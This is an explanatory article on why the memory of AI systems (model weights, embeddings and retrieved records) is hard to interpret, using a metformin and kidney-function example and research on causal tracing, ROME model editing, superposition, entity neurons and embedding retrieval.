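# Explaining what an AI system remembers: the limits of interpreting model weights and embeddings in medical and legal decisions

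## What does it mean for an AI system to remember something?

In artificial intelligence, memory is information that a system keeps and can use later to produce an output. Systems store this information in quite different ways. A chatbot that names the capital of France without looking it up relies on numbers that its developers set during training. A shopping assistant that mentions last month's order has usually retrieved a line of text from a database. Engineers call both of these memory, but they do not mean that the program experiences remembering.

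The psychologist Endel Tulving drew a similar distinction in human memory, between semantic memory, which is memory for general facts, and episodic memory, which is memory for particular events that a person took part in. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. It says that developers value language models largely for their semantic memory, but that most current AI models have little ability to store and later retrieve a record of their own actions.

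Much of what an AI system stores is numbers that no person can read. This is not a problem for many purposes, but it becomes one when someone has to justify a decision. A doctor who changes a prescription on an AI system's advice, or a judge who relies on its assessment, may have to explain what that advice or assessment was based on.

### How a language model works

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text goes on. It works in this order:

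```
text
  → tokens
  → vectors
  → layers (attention, then feed-forward, many times over)
  → a probability for every possible next token
```

The program might be given the unfinished sentence "The patient's eGFR is 28, so metformin should be". Metformin is a common drug for type 2 diabetes, and eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate) measures how well the kidneys filter blood. The program first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. At this point the vector for "28" is the same whether 28 is a kidney value, an age or a house number.

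The layers change that. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. For the last token, "be", the program computes how much each earlier token matters and adds information from each in proportion, so the vector at "be" also reflects "28" and "metformin". The second, the feed-forward part, transforms each vector separately by multiplying it with large tables of numbers. A big model repeats both steps through dozens of layers.

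At the end the program turns the last vector into a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

*p*(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "stopped", "continued" and "reduced", with scores of 4, 2 and 1. The formula gives them probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next token.

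This process uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the numbers in the tables, and there are often many billions of them. Developers set them by running the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. After training, the weights normally stay the same for every patient and every question. Activations are the intermediate results, the vectors as they pass through the layers, and the program computes them anew for each input.

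If "stopped" gets a high probability, that is because these weights, applied to this input, gave it a high score. None of these steps involves reading from a file of facts.

### Three forms of memory

Parametric memory is the knowledge stored in a model's weights, which are also called parameters. Developers can add to it by further training, or fine-tuning. *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zhang, Bo and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers of Huatuo fine-tuned Llama, a general-purpose model, on Chinese medical knowledge bases. The medical knowledge is then stored in the same weights as everything else in the model. Anyone with access to the weights can print them out, but the printout is a list of unlabeled numbers, and it is difficult to explain how a fact comes to be spread over them.

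Embedding-based memory is stored outside the model. The system keeps records, usually as text, and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that is similar for records with similar content. In the usual procedure, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the embeddings serve as an index. When a question arrives, the system computes its embedding, scores every stored record by how well the record's embedding matches the question's, and retrieves the few records with the best scores. MemoryBank, a memory module for chatbots, searches past conversations this way.

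The remaining form is text in the model's input, which includes the user's question, the developer's instructions and anything else the system places there. A fetched record can affect the answer only if it is in the input. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches records from a store and adds them to the input, and the model generates an answer from the whole input. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "memory" for something broader than RAG or a long input. Under its definition, a memory system also needs ways to decide what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and how to delete.

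A person can read the input text and a stored record, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way. Embedding-based memory is only partly readable, because the record is ordinary prose but the embedding used to select it is a row of numbers. A doctor can check the guideline passage that a search returned, but cannot tell from the embedding why the search returned that passage rather than the one next to it.

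Zhang and colleagues regard textual memory as the more explainable kind because people understand language, but they add that its information density is lower. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, make a similar comparison and describe another variety, latent memory, which includes activations that a system saves for reuse. (Han and colleagues count saved activations as parametric memory, so the terms vary between surveys.) Latent memory is also hard to read, which Hu and colleagues list as an advantage when the information is private.

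### One piece of advice, three possible sources

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant made up of a language model and two searchable stores, one of guidelines and one of patient notes. A clinician asks about a patient with type 2 diabetes who takes metformin and whose eGFR has fallen to 28 mL/min/1.73 m². The assistant recommends stopping the metformin.

The advice agrees with current US labelling. Under A-S Medication Solutions' *Metformin Hydrochloride tablets, for oral use* (2026), a label in effect since February 2026, clinicians should not use metformin in patients with an eGFR below 30 and should stop it if eGFR falls below 30 during treatment. The label also recommends against starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45, and calls for weighing benefit against risk if eGFR falls below 45 in a patient already taking it. A-S Medication Solutions only repackages and relabels a generic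 version, but FDA (2016), the US drug regulator, required the same thresholds for all medicines that contain metformin. The danger is lactic acidosis, a build-up of lactic acid in the blood that can be fatal.

So the answer is right, and the clinician still does not know what it rests on. It could rest on any of these, or on several at once:

- A rule learned in training. The training text very probably included drug labels, textbooks and web pages about metformin, and the weights may hold some version of the threshold.
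- A retrieved guideline passage. The search may have found the hospital's own guidance on metformin and kidney function and placed it in the input.
- A stored patient note. A kidney specialist may have written last month that this patient should come off the drug.

In DeChant's terms, the learned rule is semantic memory. The note is closer to episodic memory because it records one event in one patient's care. However, it would be the assistant's own episodic memory only if it recorded something the assistant had done.

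### Content, origin and use

An explanation of memory may have to cover what the system has stored (content), where that came from (origin), and whether it affected this particular output (use). People often treat these as the same thing, and the metformin case shows why that leads to mistakes.

Suppose the hospital's engineers switch off both stores and ask the model about many invented patients with an eGFR of 28, and it still answers that metformin should be stopped. This is decent evidence that the weights hold some rule about metformin and kidneys, but it doesn't show which rule. Until April 2016, US labels used the blood concentration of creatinine, a waste product, instead of eGFR. *Rates of Metformin Use in Stage 3b Chronic Kidney Disease Rose* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the old limit corresponded roughly to an eGFR below 60. Both the old rule and the current one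 exclude metformin for a patient at 28, so the model could have learned the correct answer from obsolete text. Asking about patients at 50 would help show which rule the weights hold, because the old rule roughly excludes metformin at that level and the current label permits it. It would still not identify the documents the model learned the rule from, because ordinary training keeps no record of which document changed which weight.

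With the stores switched back on, the log shows that the search returned a passage from the current label, with its date and publisher. This establishes what the passage contains and where it came from, but not whether the model used it. The model gave the same answer when the stores were off, so it may have produced this one in much the same way, without using the passage.

Suppose the engineers delete the patient note from the input and the advice changes. This shows that the note affected the advice, but not that the note was accurate or belonged to the right patient. It also doesn't show that the specialist's opinion made the difference. The note may have been the only place where the figure 28 appeared. In that case, deleting it would have removed a fact about the patient that the advice needed, while the rule about the drug, which the advice also needed, came from somewhere else.

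In a survey comparing types of memory, Han and colleagues ask whether a memory is only recalled or also causes the system to perform better later. They rate parametric memory as having the weakest support for auditing and deletion, and external stores as having the strongest support for provenance, meaning records of where an item came from.

However, being able to read a system's stored records doesn't by itself show which ones it used. Hu and colleagues write that text memory lets people trace an agent's decisions back to specific items in the store. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that keep memory over long periods, defines auditing as reconstructing which records justified an action, and that is possible only if the system wrote down the provenance at the time. Otherwise, an auditor can inspect the records as they now stand but can only guess which of them caused the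 behaviour. For the hospital, this means that a store of readable guidelines may still leave the clinician's question unanswered.

### The claim that opaque memory limits use in medicine and law

Several surveys argue that because people cannot read this memory, they are restricted in where they can use it. Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote that the lack of interpretability of memory stored in model weights can be a hindrance in fields that require a high level of trust, such as medicine. In *A Scenario-Driven Cognitive Approach to Next-Generation AI Memory* (2025), Cai, Cheng and colleagues wrote that embeddings as well as model parameters lack transparency, and that this limits the use of AI in fields such as healthcare and law, where traceable reasoning is essential. Hu and colleagues recommend text memory for legal, compliance and other high-stakes work that needs verifiable provenance.

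The agreement is weaker than it looks because it rests on reviewers' judgements, not findings. Cai and colleagues support their judgement with a chart in which they rate four ways of storing knowledge (model weights, relational databases, vector databases and knowledge graphs) on six qualities, including interpretability. They ran no experiment showing that clinicians or lawyers could not trace an answer, and for the sentence about interpretability they cite two general works on explaining machine learning. They also score their own proposed memory architecture against six others, giving up to three stars for each of ten qualities. Theirs gets 30 out of 30, and the others get between 15 and 24. They were still planning to validate the architecture in healthcare when they wrote. The claim about opaque memory may still be true, but the chart of storage methods adds very little support for it.

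Hu and colleagues list professional and domain-expert responses among the jobs that suit parametric memory, and these seem to include much of what a hospital assistant does. A designer who follows their advice might well leave general medical knowledge in the weights and keep the patient's record as text. The rule about metformin would then be in the weights, where nobody can look it up.

There are two claims here, and they need different evidence. Experiments on models can test the technical claim that weights and embeddings do not yield a traceable account of an answer. The claim that practitioners in medicine and law cannot properly work without such an account depends on what doctors, patients, courts and regulators require, and Cai and colleagues assert it in half a sentence. The word "limits" is also unclear. It could mean that a hospital refuses to install the assistant because nobody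 can trace its advice, or that the hospital installs it anyway and has no good answer when a patient asks why the metformin was stopped.

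## Why can no one point to the weight that holds a fact?

When the hospital's assistant has both of its stores switched off and advises stopping metformin, the rule must come from the model's weights. If someone wanted to check or correct the rule, the engineers could not tell them which weights hold it. Researchers have learned a good deal about how language models recall simple facts, but most of their findings are evidence against a fact being stored in one place.

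### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The search for stored facts has concentrated on the feed-forward part of each layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these parts contain about two-thirds of the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work as a memory that looks things up by similarity. Apart from some added constants, a feed-forward part computes

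FF(*x*) = *f*(*x* · *K*ᵀ) · *V*

Here *x* is the incoming vector, *K* and *V* are two tables of weights, and *f* is a simple function that turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of *K* is a key, and the matching row of *V* is its value. The calculation has three steps:

1. The program compares *x* with every key by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results (the dot product). A key that points in a similar direction to *x* gets a high score.
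2. The function *f* sets negative scores to zero, which leaves a coefficient *m*ᵢ for each key.
3. The program multiplies each value by its key's coefficient and adds everything up, so the output is *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + … over all the keys.

A key together with its value is what researchers usually mean by a neuron in these layers.

Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys in each layer. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 training snippets that gave each key its highest coefficients, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and an average of 3.6 per key. One key in the lowest layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in a higher layer responded to text about television shows.

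The values were harder to interpret. If one treats a value as a prediction of the next word, its top choice matched the word that followed the key's best-matching snippet up to 3.5% of the time in the upper layers, and almost never in the lower ones. A random guess would match 0.0004% of the time, so the values do carry information, but few can be interpreted on their own.

The engineers could find the key that responds to metformin and kidney function and read off its value, but the third step adds that value to many others. When Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 new snippets through the model, between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer typically had a coefficient above zero, so the output was a sum of hundreds of values. In every layer, for at least about 68% of the snippets, the word ranked highest by the sum was not ranked highest by any single value. Usually no single neuron holds the layer's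 answer, even though each neuron has a recognizable pattern.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this description and compares these neurons with sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for separating activations into components.

### A memory small enough to check by hand

*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to read the same tables. Geva and colleagues count each neuron as one entry in the memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the whole list of coefficients as the key, which the second table of weights, *W*, turns into a value. One table can hold many such associations at once and is called an associative memory. An associative memory with two facts is small enough to work out in full.

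Suppose the key for metformin is *k*₁ = (1, 0) and the key for insulin is *k*₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The values, which stand for what the model should recall about each drug, are *v*₁ = (1, 1) and *v*₂ = (1, −1). To store one pair, multiply every number in the value by every number in the key. To store both, add the two results:

```
metformin             insulin                 W

[ 1   0 ]      [  0.6   0.8 ]      [ 1.6   0.8 ]
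[ 1   0 ]  +   [ -0.6  -0.8 ]  =   [ 0.4  -0.8 ]
```

Recalling a fact means multiplying *W* by its key. For metformin this gives (1.6, 0.4), when it should give (1, 1). The error is exactly 0.6 times the insulin value:

*Wk*₁ = *v*₁(*k*₁ · *k*₁) + *v*₂(*k*₂ · *k*₁) = *v*₁ + 0.6*v*₂

The 0.6 is the dot product of the two keys, which measures how much they overlap. If the keys were at right angles, it would be zero and the recall would be perfect. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) uses the same construction, with a sum of such products in place of a feed-forward layer. Recall works there because the keys are nearly at right angles.

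Now suppose that someone has only *W* and wants to know which of its four numbers hold the metformin fact. The 1.6 is 1 from metformin plus 0.6 from insulin, and the 0.4 below it is 1 from metformin minus 0.6 from insulin. The right-hand column comes from insulin alone. Nobody could work out these contributions from *W* alone, because other pairs of facts produce the same table. For example, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) with the values (1.6, 0.4) and (0.8, −0.8) also give *W*, but in that case the left-hand column comes from metformin alone. Adding the two tables erased the information about how much each fact contributed.

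Training mixes contributions in a similar way on a vast scale. The usual training procedure, gradient descent, makes repeated small adjustments to tables like *W*, which are called linear layers. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), any linear layer trained this way can be written as a function of its training examples. In effect, each example adds its own small table to the total. Someone with a full record of those additions could separate them, but the file of weights contains only the total.

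### More features than dimensions

The keys for metformin and insulin did not have to overlap, because two dimensions have room for two directions at right angles. A model that represents more things than it has dimensions doesn't have that option. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this superposition. The things in question are features, meaning roughly properties of the input such as the colour red or a dog's snout, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. (They discuss three definitions of a feature and do not commit to any of them.)

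"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a very small network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When every feature was usually present, the network gave the two most important features one number each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

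The pentagon works only because the features are rarely present together. Suppose the five directions are evenly spaced and only feature 1 is on, with strength 1. Taking the dot product with each direction gives 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, only feature 1 is left. Now suppose features 1 and 3 are both on. They partly cancel, so each reads 0.19 and is set to zero after the subtraction. Feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.62 and stays positive, so the network reconstructs only feature 2, which is off.

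*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how to collect these overlaps in one table, with each feature's strength on the diagonal and the interference everywhere else. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same kind of toy network but makes all features equally important. The directions can stay at right angles as long as the network represents no more features than it has dimensions. Beyond that, they have to overlap.

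A large model can store many more features than it has dimensions. A space with *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Features stored along these directions interfere only a little, provided that few are active at once. This makes the model harder to interpret. When features outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues write that neurons in large language models rarely seem to match a single clean feature.

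They also point out that the individual numbers in some parts of a model have no special meaning. One could scramble the vectors that pass between layers with an invertible transformation and build the reverse transformation into the weights that come next. The new model would behave identically, but an engineer who had found "the metformin number" in the original would find a different number in the same position.

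Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how much of their toy network's behaviour carries over to real models. The network shows that superposition can happen and why it would be useful, but not how much superposition a medical chatbot contains.

### Finding the states that matter

Even if nobody can read the weights, researchers can experiment on the model while it runs. Meng and colleagues developed a method for this, causal tracing. It works on facts that consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of Seattle", and it takes three runs of the model:

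1. In the clean run, the model gets the sentence without its last word. The program saves every internal state, meaning the vector at each token after each layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about. It will probably give a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, the program adds the same noise but puts back one saved state, at one token and one layer. The rest of the calculation continues from there.

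The indirect effect of that state is how much of the right answer it brings back:

IE = *P*(Seattle | corrupted, with the state restored) − *P*(Seattle | corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring a particular state raised the probability to 40.1%, that state's indirect effect would be 40 percentage points. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of the states that matter.

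Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. They also separately restored the contributions of a layer's two parts at that token. Restoring the feed-forward contribution recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring the attention contribution at most 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

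This is evidence that recall is not spread evenly over the model. But the map shows states, which are activations rather than weights, and a restored state at layer 15 may contain information that earlier layers put there. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, so they didn't claim that a fact has a unique location.

To test the weights themselves, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one feed-forward table as an associative memory like *W* above and makes a chosen key return a new value while disturbing the other memories as little as possible. On a test with 10,000 records, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer after 99.8% of the edits. Being able to rewrite facts at the place where tracing found them seems to confirm that they were stored there.

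### Editing works in the wrong places too

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact. If it does, edits should work better at layers where tracing shows a large effect. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already completed correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how strongly each layer affected the answer, then used the editing method ROME to write a false answer into the model at various layers and measured how well each edit worked.

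Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing located the fact. At layer 6, the usual layer to edit in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%. Tracing also located many facts outside the layers that editors normally change, yet the edits still worked.

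ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which limits what these percentages show. Most layers had few failures to predict, so much of what "layer" explains is probably the difference between the last layer and the rest. The original assumption still lacks support, though. If an edit succeeds at nearly every layer, its success at one layer is very weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

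Hase and colleagues also tried changing the editing task to match causal tracing more closely. In one version, the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise on the subject, which copies the conditions of tracing. Tracing results then related to edit success, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

The two-drug memory shows how an edit can work without hitting the place where a fact is stored. Suppose an engineer wants metformin to return (−1, −1) and insulin to stay as it is. ROME's formula is

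*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ

where *C* describes the keys already in the memory and Λ is proportional to the difference between the value the engineer wants and the value *W* returns now. Using just the two keys to compute *C*, the result is

```
before                after

[ 1.6   0.8 ]         [ -1   2.75 ]
[ 0.4  -0.8 ]         [ -1   0.25 ]
```

Metformin now returns (−1, −1), and insulin still returns (1.6, −0.4). The edit did exactly what was intended, but it changed all four numbers, including those in the right-hand column, to which the metformin fact had contributed nothing. The engineer has shown that editing this table can override the fact, but not which numbers held it.

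Something similar seems to happen in real models. In one demonstration of their tool for watching edits, Benz and colleagues changed Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL from South Africa to Germany. In the original model, a word connected with South Africa first appears among the top ten candidates at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" is already the top candidate at layer 24. If the edit had just replaced the old fact, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. This is only one example, but it suggests that the edit added a shortcut.

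### Does the location hold still?

A fact's location is only useful to an engineer if it doesn't depend on the wording of the question. Benz and colleagues traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris using three sentences, again in GPT-2 XL, and each led to a different layer. "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" traced to layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" to layer 12, and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" to layer 20. For the Space Needle, two wordings traced to layers 18 and 14. For both, "Seattle" was already among the ten leading candidates by layer 3, probably because the sentence contained "downtown".

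They ran these few cases to demonstrate the tool, and they say that firm conclusions would require a deeper investigation. The results did tend to fall in a similar region of the model's 48 layers, so the trace seems to identify the approximate region reasonably well but is poor at identifying a single layer.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give better evidence that models recall facts in a particular region. They compared two ordinary language models with two diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. All four had the same main site for recalling facts, the feed-forward parts of the early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject. Park and Jo also switched off feed-forward parts as a separate check, and the result agreed. The shared site is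 striking because the two kinds of model are trained so differently, although the effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. But the layers where edits worked best overlapped with the traced site without matching it exactly, so Park and Jo chose where to edit by testing edits.

The results are less uniform across model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, examined 17 models using 100 facts. In most of the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early feed-forward states had the largest effect. In the Qwen models and in DeepSeek models derived from them, early attention also had a large effect, and in some of them it was larger than that of the feed-forward states.

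Choe and colleagues' tests also gave conflicting results. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, restoring the output of early attention brought back much of the answer. But when they restored the subject's state and kept the most important attention layer corrupted, the recovery shrank by only 8%, compared with 84% when they did the same to a feed-forward layer. A third test, which set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero, again showed a large role for early attention. They think information in attention can flow around a single blocked layer. Park and Jo, working with a larger Qwen model, found early attention to be only a secondary contributor. An engineer who reports where a fact is stored would therefore also have to report which model and which test the answer comes from.

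### More than one route to the same answer

Blocking one layer may have little effect because the model can produce the answer another way. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for these alternatives in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They tested LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen3, with 8 billion weights each, on 2,000 facts that each model recalled correctly.

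One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". They first find the earliest layer after which the model needs no further processing of the name "Angela Merkel". Then they try skipping layers before that point by replacing the Merkel states with states from the same sentence about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", the skipped layer was not necessary. They skip as many layers as possible at each step until they have a short list of layers that is enough for the right answer. They call this list a path.

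The models finished processing the name quite early, after layer 5 on average in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen, but it took them several layers. The average path had about 6 steps in LLaMA and 8 in Qwen, counting the initial lookup of the token vectors, and 33.1% of LLaMA's paths and 78.6% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. So for most facts, the retrieval did not happen in a single layer.

A second search, which was allowed to use later layers, found a different path to the same answer for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and ended deeper in the model. For about a third of the facts in each model, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other still gave the right answer.

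The search takes the largest possible jump at each step and doesn't try every combination of layers, so it has probably missed some paths. More seriously, Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that they found the alternative paths by forcing the model to run without its normal states, and that they don't know whether it uses these paths in an ordinary run. The paths may be useless leftovers from training. Where the paths ended also depended on what the researchers fed into the skipped layers. With a milder replacement, the average end point in LLaMA moved from layer 14 to layer 18.

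The 80% figure describes what the models can do, not how they normally answer. In the metformin case, it is evidence about content, not use. It still matters for anyone who wants to remove a fact. If the engineers disabled the layers that normally produce the metformin rule and the assistant kept giving the same advice, this would not prove that they had picked the wrong layers. Hochman and colleagues also suggest that this kind of redundancy explains the result of Hase and colleagues, because an edit can succeed at any step the answer has to pass through, wherever the knowledge is.

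### Single neurons for single entities

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the view that knowledge is scattered. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", an old hypothesis in neuroscience that a single brain cell might stand for a single person. Yona and colleagues looked for the equivalent in language models, a neuron devoted to one entity such as Barack Obama or Paris.

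For each of 200 popular entities, they gave the model a series of phrases like "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and measured every feed-forward neuron at the last token of the name. They scored the neurons by

*S* = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation of the activation)

after adjusting each neuron for its normal level of activity. A high score means that the neuron is strongly active whenever the entity comes up, whatever the phrase is about. The top neuron became the candidate for that entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 28 layers, 99% of the candidates were in the first six, although the method searched all of them.

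Then they tested whether the candidate neurons affected recall. Multiplying the activation of the Obama neuron by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about Obama to 12% of its normal level, measured using the probabilities of the right answers. Recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 99.6%. Across the 200 entities, 131 neurons passed this test, meaning that suppressing the neuron badly damaged recall for the matching entity without breaking the model in general.

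Yona and colleagues also ran the reverse test, with more impressive results. They replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X the average internal state of many entities. Then they switched on a single neuron. The test succeeded if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens. Switching on the right neuron succeeded for 63.3% of the 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the real name. With the average state alone, or with another entity's neuron, the figure was 1.8%.

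These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that everything in a model is spread throughout it. The neurons also seem to represent the entity rather than a particular spelling of its name. Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron as the correct spelling, and the name of Paris led to one neuron in several scripts. Yona and colleagues repeated the search on the version of the model that its developers had trained further to follow instructions, and found the same top neuron as before for 190 of the 200 entities.

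There are some weaknesses. Multiplying by −3 is a harsher intervention than switching a neuron off, because it pushes the model away from the entity instead of just withholding the neuron's contribution. In the injection test, the researchers tried several strengths for each entity and reported the best one, which they acknowledge may make the results look better than a fixed setting would. And the results are much weaker in other model families:

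| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test, of 200 | Of those, passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The injection column counts whole entities and uses a stricter standard than the 63.3% figure, which counts individual questions. OLMo does about as well as Qwen2.5 once a neuron has passed the suppression test, but suppressing a neuron in OLMo also affected the comparison entity. Yona and colleagues conclude that entity neurons are reproducible but depend on the model.

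### Is access to an entity the same as storage of a fact?

Even if every model had a dedicated neuron for every entity, it would not follow that anyone could point to the weight that holds a fact. The same Obama neuron helps the model answer both who Obama's wife is and where he was born. The question supplies the relation (wife or birthplace), and something in the model has to combine it with the entity to produce "Michelle" or "Hawaii". Yona and colleagues call these neurons "access points" to factual circuits that are distributed over the model.

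This makes their result more compatible with that of Hochman and colleagues than it first appears, and neither rules out the other. A neuron in an early layer may identify who the sentence is about, and the model may then need several more layers to produce a particular fact about that person. Both groups tested versions of LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, but the evidence for entity neurons is weaker in those models than in Qwen2.5-7B, which Hochman and colleagues did not test.

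A neuron's value is a long list of numbers, so it might contain a good deal about Obama, including his wife's name. The experiments don't exclude this. But to show that the neuron stores a particular fact, researchers would have to change the neuron so that the model gets Obama's wife wrong and his birthplace right. Yona and colleagues tried something close to this in a single case, searching for a small change that would give Obama a different spouse without altering facts such as his birthplace and party. However, they applied the change to the full internal state at the layer of the Obama neuron, so it doesn't isolate what the neuron itself contributes.

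Some entities also share a neuron. In the full list for Qwen2.5-7B, Japan shares one with the Empire of Japan, and Madrid shares one with the football club Atlético de Madrid. The entities in each pair are related, which suggests that the neuron corresponds to a cluster of related things. A model might likewise have one neuron for two related drugs.

There is also a gap between all these experiments and the metformin rule. The facts in them are simple ones with short answers, like the city a tower is in. The metformin rule has a condition in it: the advice depends on whether a number in the patient's record is below 30. To apply it, the model has to recognize the drug, find the eGFR in the text, compare it with a threshold and turn the result into advice. None of the tests described here traced a rule of that kind, and it would be surprising if it turned out to be easier to locate than the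 position of the Eiffel Tower. (Passages that a model can repeat word for word are a different matter again, with legal questions of their own.)

If the hospital's model did have a metformin neuron, the engineers could suppress it and see whether the advice changed. The model would probably lose the drug's dose and side effects along with the kidney rule. The engineers would learn only that the model needs to recognize metformin to give advice about it, not whether the threshold in its weights is the current one or the old one.

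## Why is it hard to say why a stored record was retrieved?

The hospital's search picked the metformin passage from the current drug label by comparing lists of numbers. A reader can't tell from the log why it picked that passage over thousands of others, perhaps including one from an older label.

### From a question to a list of records

Steps 1 and 2 below happen once, before anyone asks anything. Steps 3 to 5 happen for every question.

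1. A program splits each document into chunks, often of a few hundred words. If it cuts between "metformin" and "eGFR below 30", neither chunk contains the whole rule.
2. A neural network called an encoder turns each chunk into an embedding, and the system stores the embedding next to the text.
3. When the clinician asks a question, an encoder turns the question into a vector *q* of the same length.
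4. The system compares *q* with the stored vectors, usually by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
5. The system sorts the records by score and returns the top *k*, perhaps five or ten.

The formula in step 4 is

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

where *d* is the vector of a stored record, *q* · *d* is the dot product, and |*q*| and |*d*| are the lengths of the vectors.

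Comparing *q* with millions of vectors takes too long, so large systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search. One common version groups the vectors into clusters in advance and searches only the few clusters closest to the question. It can therefore miss a good match in a cluster it skipped.

*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) calls the stored vectors a frozen index because the system computes them in advance and reuses them for every question. The encoder therefore had to turn the label passage into one vector before anyone asked about a patient with an eGFR of 28.

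A good log records the question, the encoder version, and the score and rank of each retrieved chunk. An auditor can repeat the search and confirm that the current label scored, say, 0.83 and the old one 0.82. That fully describes the procedure, but a clinician can't do much with that difference in scores. According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025), a high score may reflect shared meaning, a looser relation between the texts, relevance to the question, or merely overlapping words.

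Explaining why a record is missing is even harder, because ordinary logs list only what the search returned. If the search did not return the kidney specialist's note, the program may have split the note in a bad place, the approximate search may have skipped its cluster, or it may have ranked sixth when *k* was five. Engineers can test for these causes by looking at the chunks, running an exact search and raising *k*. If the note is intact and still scores low, the cause lies in the vectors, and these tests cannot explain it.

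### The same score from different numbers

One might look for the reason in the coordinates that contributed most to the score. Suppose the question and the record have only two numbers each, *q* = (0.8, 0.6) and *d* = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine is just the dot product:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96

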